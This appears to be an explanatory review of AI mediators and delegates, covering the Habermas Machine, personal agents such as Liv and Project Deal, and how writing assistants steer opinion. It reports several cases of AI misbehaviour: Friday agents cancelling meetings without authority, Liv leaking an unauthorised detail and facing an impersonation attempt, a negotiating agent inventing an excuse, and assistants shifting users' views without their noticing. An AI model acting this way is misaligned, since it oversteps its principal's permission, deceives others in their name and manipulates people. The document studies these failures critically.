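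People can still lie about their order of preference. If the two traders who favour A pretend that B is their last choice, C beats B by 4 to 1, B beats A by 3 to 2 and A beats C by 3 to 2. Under the Schulze method, A and C now tie. If a coin toss breaks the tie, these traders have given up their second choice for an even chance of their first or their last. The LessWrong explainer gives robustness to strategic voting as one reason for choosing the method, but strategic voting can still change the result.

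People can also exaggerate before any vote, because the predicted rankings depend on what they write. A trader who is willing to share the cost could write that anything except C would drive them off the forum. That might shift both the drafts and the predicted votes towards C. The real votes limit this effect, but participants can only vote for statements that got through the simulated election. The designers acknowledge that the system assumes sincere opinions and that people who use it repeatedly may learn to manipulate it.

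### What the experiments found

The research involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received instructions on writing good statements and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. For every question, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, with no round of critiques. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

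The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more when the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, though not significantly better at including the minority's. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so we can't infer from the machine's 56 to 44 lead how it would compare with a professional facilitator. Its advantage in speed was clearer, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

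The researchers also measured how divided the groups were, using the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed. A group split 80 to 20 scores 60, and an evenly split group scores 0. In three experiments with 1,692 people, groups became less divided, with the score rising by about 8 points on average. In the first experiment, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

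In 75 other groups, people only read and rated each other's opinions, and the score didn't change, so learning what the others thought was not enough to produce convergence. However, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds that a human mediator's statement had won. The effect may come more from having people respond to a shared text than from the AI.

The researchers removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. The simulated election contributed most to the groups' support for the statements, so choosing well among many drafts evidently helped more than training the model to write better ones. The model that predicts the rankings is tiny by current standards, yet it outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model that relied only on a prompt. Current models may well have closed that gap.

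Critiques also helped, as participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have valued it more just because they had worked on it, so in a further experiment 50 groups wrote critiques and then ranked statements by two versions of the machine. Only one version had received the critiques, and its statements ranked higher.

Revision also changed whose views the statements reflected. The researchers converted each text into numbers and placed it on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the position in question. They then calculated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. If the majority stands at +1 on such a line and the minority at −1, a statement that gives the minority a weight of *w* stands at

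(1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × (−1) = 1 − 2*w*

The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. The first statements gave it a weight of 0.29, equal to its share, which would put them at 0.42 on this line. The revised statements gave it 0.36, which would move them to 0.28. According to the researchers, the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority criticises it and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

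But the participants themselves tended to move toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. A dissenter could therefore see more of their own view in the final text but have fewer allies than before. The measure is also crude, because a text can be halfway between for and against and still leave out the minority's reasons.

Finally, a representative sample of 200 people from the UK discussed nine questions in three weekly online sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Since every group used the same machine, a slant in its statements could have pushed them all the same way. The researchers found no significant link between slant and changes of view, but the estimate (0.11,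 p = .15) doesn't rule out a modest one. The participants heard no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

### Is agreement the right aim?

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the designers misread Habermas. On his reading, Habermas thinks that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but may not reach it. The machine has to deliver a statement every time, so a group whose positions are irreconcilable counts as a failure. If the traders' real quarrel is about whether sellers are honest, a well-worded paragraph on sharing repair costs could hide it. Habermas himself was apparently "horrified" by the project and had not given permission for the use of his name, but this account is second-hand, from a writer called Ross quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026).

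Palomo Hernández also objects that people write and vote alone. They never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it, and he thinks people should form their preferences through such exchanges. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should strengthen the human, relational side of deliberation. The designers can reply that privacy protects people from social pressure and that many participants did change their minds. But their experiments can't settle the matter because they never compared the machine with a real discussion. The groups without a mediator only rated each other's written opinions.

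Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. He also raises concerns about moral inclusivity and people's practical autonomy.

The choice of voting rule is also open to objection. Palomo Hernández calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction. This criticism fits the 2022 version, which could add up predicted agreement, better than the 2024 version, which counts rankings. But he is right that the choice is political. Suppose three traders rank the statements A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. A wins under the Schulze method because it beats each of the others by 3 to 2, even though two traders rank it last and nobody ranks B last. B would win under a rule that protects the least satisfied member. Whoever chooses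 the rule decides whether the minority gets a compromise, and in these experiments Google DeepMind chose it.

The designers controlled the agenda too. An LLM generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and the researchers removed those that might provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández thinks this narrows what counts as politics, though he grants that groups could use the machine for their own questions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises a joint article in which Palomo Hernández and Oleart argue more broadly that treating democracy's troubles as technical problems takes the politics out of them.

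In their January 2026 paper, the designers answer part of this. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, without necessarily believing it. A statement could therefore record that the traders agree on prompt refunds but disagree about undated damage, which would give them an agenda for their next debate. The designers regard the statements as proposals that people can reject. They also say that others could adjust the voting rule, for example to give minorities more influence, which makes it clear that the rule is a choice someone still has to make.

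For fairness, the model that predicts rankings should be equally accurate for everyone, but Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that LLMs may understand people less well when they write in non-standard English. A trader who writes awkwardly might be assigned a vote they would never have cast. One remedy would be to show people their predicted rankings and let them make corrections. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that the current design doesn't ensure that the candidate statements cover the range of opinions in the group. They leave open who should train and run such a system, and whether people would take part in good faith if real decisions depended on it.

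Some people might not take part at all. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, discusses the machine's results alongside a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. They weren't judging actual AI statements, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, the group's statement will lack their views, even if the machine treats all participants fairly.

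### Larger groups and coalitions

The experiments involved no more than five opinions at a time. An LLM can take in a thousand, but the designers warn that a statement acceptable to a thousand people might be short and bland. It would also be hard to check that the statement reflects what the participants wrote. The designers suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the result at each level.

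Nobody had tested this when the designers proposed it, and it could make it harder to notice when some views are lost. If two people at each of 100 tables raise the same objection and every table's statement omits it, the statements at higher levels won't show that 200 people shared it. *Habermolt* points out that a better machine doesn't reduce the effort for each participant, who still has to read, write and come back.

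Zaghouani proposes a design that would make omissions easier to detect. Each clause of a statement links to the contributions behind it, and the system checks a link by removing a contribution and regenerating the text. The statement must include a line naming any unresolved conflict of values. Participants can challenge a clause that misrepresents them, and people must ratify the result and can veto it. The design has no test results yet. A method similar to the Habermas Machine's has come closer to practical use on Community Notes, the feature that lets X users add context to posts. The designers cite early evidence from De and colleagues (2025) that it can improve the notes.

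Another approach is to look for a text that a majority prefers to the status quo. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, simulated groups of 10 to 1,000 agents, each with an ideal sentence of up to 15 words about how to deal with global warming. Every agent starts as a coalition of one, and the coalitions merge as follows:

1. The mediator picks a coalition and the one whose sentence is closest to it.
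2. GPT-3.5 writes ten sentences that combine the two.
3. A program converts the sentences into numbers and chooses the one nearest to the average of the two originals, weighted by the size of each coalition. If one has three members and the other has one, the larger coalition's sentence counts three times as much.
4. In the simplest version, each member joins the new coalition if its sentence is closer to their ideal than the status quo is.
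5. The process stops when a coalition contains a majority.

With the best prompt, this took 4.8 rounds on average. It took 7.5 when GPT-3.5 wrote only one sentence per round and 41.8 when it wrote random sentences. Choosing from several drafts helped, as it did with the Habermas Machine.

The speed may not carry over to people. The agents' preferences were distances between sentences, and by that measure "ban coal" and "don't ban coal" may be close together. The agents also compared each proposal with the status quo rather than with their current coalition's text, so they could abandon that text for one they liked less. Briman and colleagues leave the study of agents that misreport their preferences to future work.

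Stopping at a majority can also exclude some members from the process. In one of the paper's examples, two of three agents unite around a compromise and the process ends before the third has received any proposal. On a forum with 100 traders, "the seller pays" could win as soon as 51 buyers had accepted it, without any seller being asked.

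## Agents that speak for one person to others

Even when an agent drafts their statement, the forum traders still have to write opinions, read drafts and vote. A delegate saves its principal most of this work by talking to the other person, or to that person's agent, on the principal's behalf. It works from the principal's instructions and usually has access to their mail, calendar and messages. A seller might write, "Settle the camera complaint, but don't pay more than 30 dollars," and hear nothing more until there is a deal. Meanwhile, the agent has to judge which decisions it can make without asking and how much it can repeat from what it has read.

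### When to hand a decision back

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into the first problem in 2000, when they gave their own office a team of software agents. *Electric Elves*, a paper named after the system, reports that it ran day and night from 1 June that year and could reach people through their workstations and mobile devices. Each user had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and helped find presenters, often by coordinating with other users' Fridays.

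At first, Friday learned from its user's past choices. When it wasn't sure whether to act alone, it asked the user, and if it got no answer within five minutes, it did what it predicted the user would want. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes three failures. One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another cancelled the weekly research meeting when its user didn't reply in time. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, without accounting for the nuisance to everybody else.

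These mistakes show why an agent can't rely on its confidence alone. Suppose it has a probability *q* of choosing wrongly, a wrong choice costs *L*, and asking costs *c* in interruption and delay. The user answers in time with probability *r*, and otherwise the agent does what it would have done anyway. Asking is worthwhile if

*c* < *r* × *q* × *L*

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it can cancel a meeting, the user answers half the time, and asking is as disruptive as losing five minutes. If a wrong cancellation wastes an hour, asking prevents an average loss of only 0.5 × 0.1 × 60 = 3 minutes, so the agent should go ahead without asking. If the meeting is with the director and a mistake wastes ten hours, asking prevents an average loss of 30 minutes, so the agent should ask, even though it is just as confident as before. The calculation also has to include other people's time, which the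 Friday agent that kept postponing a meeting left out.

The researchers then had Friday plan several steps ahead. It could ask the user, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, and act alone only when waiting longer would do too much harm. It chose between such sequences using a Markov decision process, which weighs each action by its likely consequences, including the choices it leaves open. The agents made many thousands of these decisions over several months, and often handed control back and forth several times when a user didn't respond.

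### What an agent may repeat

Asking the user helps only if the agent recognises that there is something to ask about, which it can easily miss when passing on a fact from the user's calendar. People tell their doctors about their health and their banks about their debts, so a list of secret topics wouldn't solve the problem. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity judges the flow of information rather than the information itself. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting the information comes from. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) list five parameters that define a flow: the type of information, its subject, the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes).

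Suppose Anna's colleague Ben invites her to dinner on Thursday. Her agent finds a cancer check-up in her calendar for that evening and has to decline the invitation.

| Parameter | The clinic informs Anna | The agent informs Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | Time and purpose of a check-up | Time and purpose of a check-up |
| Subject | Anna | Anna |
| Sender | The clinic | Anna's agent |
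| Recipient | Anna | Ben |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for her treatment | As an excuse for missing dinner |

Both columns contain the same fact, but only the left one fits the norms of medical care. Anna may tell Ben about the check-up if she likes, but giving an agent access to her calendar doesn't mean she has chosen to. The agent should therefore write something like, "Anna can't make Thursday. Would Friday suit you?" If the invitation came from the sister who is driving her to the clinic, mentioning the check-up would be fine.

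Other replies have drawbacks. "She has an appointment" is true and fairly discreet, but it invites a question. "She's travelling" keeps the secret, but it is a lie told in Anna's name, and she may have to maintain it on Friday. Ben's agent might also reasonably ask whether Anna's other commitment can move, and Anna's agent can answer "no" without giving a reason. But if it turns down every third Thursday for months, Ben's agent could work out that Anna has a regular appointment, even though each message was harmless.

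### Personal limits

Anna's own limits may be stricter or looser than the norms around her. Guo and colleagues measured the personal limits of 169 people in the US using 60 scenarios. Each scenario came from PrivacyLens, a dataset for testing whether AI agents respect privacy norms, and involved sharing something that usually shouldn't be shared. In one, someone tells a mutual friend about a domestic violence survivor's new routine.

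An LLM wrote nine versions of each message by combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In one scenario, the mildest version said that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine. The most explicit version named Emily and the support centre she had visited, and mentioned her first therapy session. Participants imagined being the sender, recipient or subject of a message that either the sender had written or the sender's AI agent had written and sent automatically. For each of ten scenarios, each participant said which versions they would be comfortable with.

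In 72% of cases, people accepted some versions of a message and rejected others, so a yes-or-no permission to share would have misrepresented them. Neither role nor delegation changed acceptance overall, but both changed what people objected to. When senders wrote about themselves, they objected to added detail more than recipients did. When the message was about someone else, senders and subjects objected to identifying information more than recipients did.

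Delegation made people less willing to accept identifying information, most clearly among recipients. When an agent sent the message for someone, recipients' acceptance of versions that named the subject fell by 28 to 30 percentage points if that person was the subject, and by 13 to 15 if somebody else was. But their acceptance of detailed messages about an unidentified third person rose by 14 to 16 points. These shifts come from an exploratory analysis by Guo and colleagues and need confirmation. If they are real, Ben may be less comfortable learning about the check-up from Anna's agent than from Anna. Ben has to know who isn't coming, so the agent can't make its message anonymous and can only leave out detail.

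The agent also can't learn Anna's limits from other people's. Two participants given the same scenario, role and sender agreed on only 59% of the versions, when random answers would agree on 50%. A single participant's answers in two different scenarios matched on 64%. People may agree more about everyday messages than about these deliberately awkward ones, but an agent would still have to ask Anna about some cases.

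But her approval of a draft wouldn't guarantee that it was free of harmful disclosures. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which people with a favourable view of AI overlooked harmful disclosures in an agent's drafts, or accepted them because the message was more useful. They also cite a benchmark in which six LLMs leaked private information in many situations. Those models are now out of date, and the benchmark tested single answers, so it doesn't measure how much an agent would reveal if another person's agent kept asking.

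### Liv, an agent among friends

Some agents already talk to their owners' friends. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, Borges and Gill (2026) describe Liv, an agent that Borges built on Anthropic's Claude. Liv had its own phone number and access to his calendar, email and credit card. For two months it took part in nine WhatsApp and Signal groups with 15 to 20 of his friends.

When a friend suggested lunch the following Friday, Borges's agent, Liv, replied that the day looked open apart from a family call at 11 pm. Borges hadn't authorised it to mention the call, and the friend needed to know only that Friday was possible. Liv consistently refused when friends tried to trick it into sharing gossip or his bank details. It handled the friendly invitation less well, where an extra detail seemed helpful. This detail was trivial, but an agent with the same habit could also reveal a medical appointment.

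Liv's memory could also leak private information. Liv kept notes in files, so if it wrote down something from a private chat with Borges and later loaded that file in a group, it could repeat the information there. Information also flowed from the group to Borges. A friend posted a photo of her baby and was hurt when Liv didn't react. She had agreed to Liv's presence, but nobody had explained that her messages and pictures could be kept in storage that only Borges controlled.

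Friends also couldn't tell who had decided what Liv's messages said. A prefix identified the messages at first, when they came from Borges's own account, and a few days later Liv got its own number. Even so, Borges might have asked for a message, Liv might have been following a standing instruction, or it might have acted on its own initiative. If Liv proposed a restaurant that a friend disliked, the friend couldn't know whether saying so would offend Borges.

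People can also exploit this confusion. One friend posed as Borges to get Liv to act for him, and Liv detected it only by checking the data attached to the messages. If the trick had worked, the group would have seen an ordinary message from a familiar contact. Borges and Gill recommend keeping a record that shows the people affected what kind of instruction led to each action. Even a short label such as "Leo asked me to book this" would help, provided the agent applied it correctly.

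Borges built Liv, analysed the conversations alone and sells a version of the agent, so his account of how attached his friends became warrants some caution. The message about the family call is better evidence because it is on record. It shows that such disclosures happen, but not how often.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People who keep control of their own messages would avoid many of these problems, but they may do worse in a negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving people the same AI help. In the study, 243 people bargained in groups of three over coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the program picked one of them at random to make the trade.

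Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each:

- An adviser proposed a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could choose on every turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't see whether they had used it.

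The researchers measured the total gain from trading as a share of the largest possible gain. Groups without AI had reached 0.537 in an earlier study. Access to a delegate raised this by 0.084, while the adviser and the coach added only 0.006 and 0.026. Some of the delegate's gain is probably chance. It was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing three kinds of help (the p-value rose from .033 to .10). It would also put these groups at about 0.62, above the 0.595 that agents reached when they played among themselves, even though people delegated only about half their proposals. The comparison is also less reliable because the groups without AI came from an earlier study, not from random assignment.

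People still preferred to stay in control. When asked what they would use in another game, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% nothing. Zhu and colleagues think this preference costs groups money because people filter out the AI's best ideas. Players with an adviser changed 29% of the proposals they asked it for, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. Players with a coach revised only about 30% of their proposals after its comments, and they stuck to their first decision 96% of the time when responding to offers.

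This explanation fits only part of the data. Trades proposed with an adviser's help created almost as much value as trades proposed by a delegate (3.20 against 3.29) and were nearly as common (158 against 160). The bigger difference was in the trades that people proposed without help, which were worth 3.11 in the delegate games and 2.68 in the adviser games. Delegates may have set a good example for the other players. The better bargainers may also have chosen to play for themselves when the only alternative was to hand over completely to a delegate, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

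Time pressure also put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the AI took more than ten of those seconds to respond. Someone with a day to answer an email could consider the advice properly. The small, even swaps that people favoured may also be sensible outside a game, where customers are more likely to return to a seller who seems fair.

### When one side has a better agent

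Everyone in the chip game had access to the same model, but in a real market one person may have a much better agent than another. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic tested the effect of such a difference with 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style. Their agents, each with a budget of $100, then traded on Slack, the company's chat platform, and closed deals without consulting anyone.

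Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. One of the Opus-only runs was real, and people exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

Stronger agents got better terms. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of roughly $20. In one case, the same seller and buyer agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and on $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents.

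The people with weaker agents hardly noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked their results from all four runs before learning which model they had had in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

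A seller who told the agent to accept $30 or more for a bike will probably find $38 fair, and nothing in the deal shows that another agent could have got $65. Participants may also have ranked their results by whether they liked the items rather than by differences of a few dollars. People who buy and sell through agents every week could lose a lot of money this way without noticing.

Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't compensate. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher prices they had asked for in the interview. Buyers who did so didn't pay significantly less. But these were friendly colleagues trading small items, and a company negotiating with a stranger may give its agent instructions that matter more.

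The experiment also shows how little an agent may know about the person it speaks for. One agent bought the person it represented a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a story for the other agent about having been busy moving into a new place. If a camera seller's agent invented something like this to excuse a late reply, the buyer would reasonably take it as the seller's own statement.

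### Delegates in a public debate

On *Habermolt*, the platform where agents join group deliberations for absent users, a false statement would misrepresent someone's political opinions. The agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a memory file. It checks the open debates at intervals the user chooses and joins those it judges it has enough information for. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed as a common position. It can also add a statement if it judges that an important view is missing. The platform combines the rankings using the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does.

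A debate has no fixed end. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of each other agent's ranking until that agent updates it. The current winner can therefore depend partly on preferences that no user or agent has expressed.

Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the interview-based opinions, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views. Still, the repeated opening suggests that the model's habits sometimes outweigh the information it has about the user. A longer memory file didn't make opinions more distinctive.

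Users can correct everything, and a weekly email shows them the action that an LLM considers most likely to misrepresent them. Yet only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory affects only its later opinions. Users have to find and fix similar mistakes in earlier debates one by one, so those with the busiest agents have the most to correct.

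The winning statements were also vague. Two LLM judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily somebody could act on them, while statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges also compared the winners with statements that a single model had written directly from all the opinions, and found that the winners represented the agents better in 62% and 93% of clear cases. However, the judges worked from the agents' files and opinions, so a statement could score well for representing a view that the user doesn't hold.

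### Personal agents on sale

Until recently, building an agent like Liv required a programmer. In September 2026, OpenAI announced Dots, personal agents that run continuously and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. They can schedule meetings, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In an example from Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a Dot detected that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester approved.

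Dots come with rules about when to act and when to ask, and users can add their own. When a Dot looks for useful work in the background, it can read the connected apps but can't send messages or change anything. This limit should prevent a Dot from cancelling a meeting overnight as Friday did, but it doesn't by itself keep private information out of later messages. A Dot might read about Anna's check-up in the background and mention it to Ben the next day, when it has permission to write to him.

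The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* describes Meta's Muse as similar to Dots in many ways. Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks. As such products spread, both sides of a conversation will more often have an agent, and the differences Anthropic found between Opus and Haiku could become differences between people on different subscriptions.

Many people would welcome some of this help. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks an agent might do. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than tasks involving their physical or mental health, and they often wanted the final say even when the agent did most of the work. But an everyday request can involve both communication and health. To decline Ben's dinner, for example, the agent has to read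 Anna's medical appointments.

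## How a mediator can steer people without their noticing

Steering means moving people's views or decisions in a direction they did not choose, whether or not anyone intended it. An agent that gradually changes what people think may leave no evidence, unlike a delegate that gives away a secret, which at least leaves a message somebody can point to.

Suppose the marketplace offers a writing assistant to the traders who are debating the rule on returns. The company may have told the assistant to favour sellers. Or it may have asked only for better writing, unaware that the model makes posts slightly more favourable to sellers. Or the traders may have no assistant but share the forum with dozens of agents, whose phrasing they gradually adopt. In each case, the traders could end up with a rule they wouldn't have written by themselves.

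### An assistant built to push

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' answers in a later survey. Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), and a repeat of the experiment on another topic had a similar result.

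Experiments published in March 2026 covered more divisive issues, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who saw biased suggestions again moved towards the AI's position, mostly without noticing. Mor Naaman, who worked on both sets of experiments, told Scientific American that warning participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not help.

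The polite rewordings that Argyle and colleagues tested did not change opinions on gun policy, whereas these biased assistants supplied arguments. The content of a tool's suggestions probably matters more than the fact that it makes them.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence works. They interviewed 19 people straight after a writing session, with a replay to jog their memories, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The assistant, based on GPT-3, suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. The researchers had instructed it to take a side in the debate about social media, which made its influence easier to see.

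People who write alone search their memory for ideas, put them into words and then judge the result. When people wrote with the assistant, a suggestion often arrived while they were still searching. They stopped to decide whether they agreed with it, and if they did, they built on it. A trader might type "When nobody knows when the damage happened" and see the assistant add "the buyer should have checked the camera on arrival". This sounds reasonable to the trader, who then writes about inspections and never mentions the seller's packaging.

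The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. But a topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay if the assistant had raised it, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text that writers had accepted word for word. This is only a correlation, and because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed, some writers would have reached the same topic anyway. Still, it fits the interviews, and it would explain why checking every sentence gives so little protection, since a writer may agree with each sentence and never think of the ones the assistant didn't suggest.

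### A lean that nobody intended

AI writing tools may spread a view on abortion or gun control even though most companies that offer them presumably don't want to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested nine LLMs from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families on 13 contested topics. The models either turned a human argument into a social media post or improved a person's existing post, as a LinkedIn feature did for more than two years. They had instructions to preserve the author's voice and meaning.

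The researchers trained five classifiers per topic to measure a text's stance by comparing it with typical texts for and against. The combined score ran from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias of an edit is the score after it minus the score before it, so an edit that moved a post from 0.60 to 0.66 would have a bias of 0.06. The main analysis left out edits that switched a post to the other side, because few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view.

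Even so, Gemma 3 12B shifted the posts on all six topics in the main test, making them more favourable on every topic except atheism. Since posts about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump became more favourable, part of this shift may reflect a tendency to sound positive rather than a political preference. The other models behaved much like Gemma, though the bias wasn't statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic.

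A company can't reliably detect such a bias by asking the model for its opinion. The opinions that models stated directly were only moderately correlated with the bias of their edits (0.41). Models' stated opinions of atheism, for example, were favourable, but their edits made other people's posts less favourable to it.

The classifiers may misjudge some posts, and Tsirtsis and colleagues would like to repeat the measurement with human readers. But one check suggests that the scores track stance. When the researchers added an increasingly conservative viewpoint to the instructions, the lean in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

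Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers on any side seem more extreme. In an evenly divided group, these exaggerations could cancel out in the average, but a lean to one side can't. Their work also suggests that readers respond to such changes. In a test with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the same writers' own paragraphs. The gap was 2.87 points where the AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and there was no significant gap where it had changed that impression little.

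### How a small lean adds up

People who read edited posts go on to write posts of their own, which the same model then edits. To study what happens over many rounds, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of how opinions spread through a network. Each person's opinion is a number from 0 to 1, and in each round everyone updates it as follows:

x(t+1) = L x(0) + m (I − L) W x(t) + (1 − m) v (I − L) **1**

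- x(0) is the list of everyone's innate opinions, and x(t) is the list of their opinions in round t.
- L holds each person's stubbornness, λ, which is the weight they give to their innate opinion. I is the identity matrix, so I − L holds the weight they leave for other people.
- W records how much each person listens to each of their contacts. Every person's weights add up to 1.
- v is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that its edits leave unchanged.
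- m is how much of an opinion survives an edit. The remaining 1 − m comes from v.
- **1** is a column of ones, which applies the AI's pull to everybody.

Without the AI, m is 1 and the last term disappears. With the AI, that term acts like an unseen contact whom everyone shares and who never changes their mind.

Suppose all the traders start at 0.5 on whether buyers should pay for undated damage, with m = 0.9 and v = 0.8. A single edit turns 0.5 into

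0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53

so it moves the view by 0.03. Because the traders are identical, the whole equation shrinks to one line:

new opinion = λ × 0.5 + (1 − λ) × (0.9 × current opinion + 0.08)

If stubbornness is 0.1, the first round takes everyone to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.527. Their next posts start from 0.527, the AI edits them to 0.554, and the second round takes everyone to 0.549. The steps get smaller, and the group settles at 0.64. That is 0.14 higher than without the AI, although no edit moved a post by more than 0.03.

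Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general formula for groups whose members are equally stubborn and have the same total influence:

final shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × average shift from one edit

With λ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.9 / 0.19, or about 4.7, which gives the 0.14. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.9, so the group settles only 0.03 higher. The network magnifies this AI's bias only if stubbornness is below about 0.47. The more easily people change their minds, the closer the group gets to the AI's neutral point of 0.8.

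The researchers also simulated real networks, including part of Twitter with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. They used edits that Gemma had made and assumed that only some users had the AI edit their posts. When 60% of users did so, the average opinion on abortion always moved in the direction of Gemma's bias, by up to 8.9 times the average shift from a single edit. The effect was strongest when the two camps were nearly equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one. The overall shift may still be modest, however, because the shift from a single edit could be small.

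Nobody has measured this build-up among real users. In the simulations, readers take every edited post as its author's true opinion, and no outside news or argument interrupts the process. The lean also needs time, so it has much more chance to grow in a forum that spends months debating returns than between a camera buyer and seller who exchange ten messages and never meet again.

### One line in a prompt

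A platform can also create or remove a slant through its instructions to the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a feature on X that has the chatbot Grok add context to other people's posts. Grok assists the reader and doesn't change the post, but it can still affect how the reader interprets it.

X has published the feature's prompt, so the researchers could run it themselves. They had Grok explain each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion five times. Each explanation contains three one-sentence claims, and GPT-5.4 sorted the resulting 1,170 claims into pro-choice, neutral and pro-life.

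For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4% opposed it. In a statistical model that accounted for repeated claims about the same post, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 9 to 38 points.

The prompt contains four guidelines on what makes a good answer. The researchers removed them one at a time and found that one, an instruction to give "truthful and based insights" that challenge "mainstream narratives", accounted for most of the gap. Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the gap was no longer statistically significant. The sample of 78 posts is small, so this doesn't prove that the rest of the prompt is neutral.

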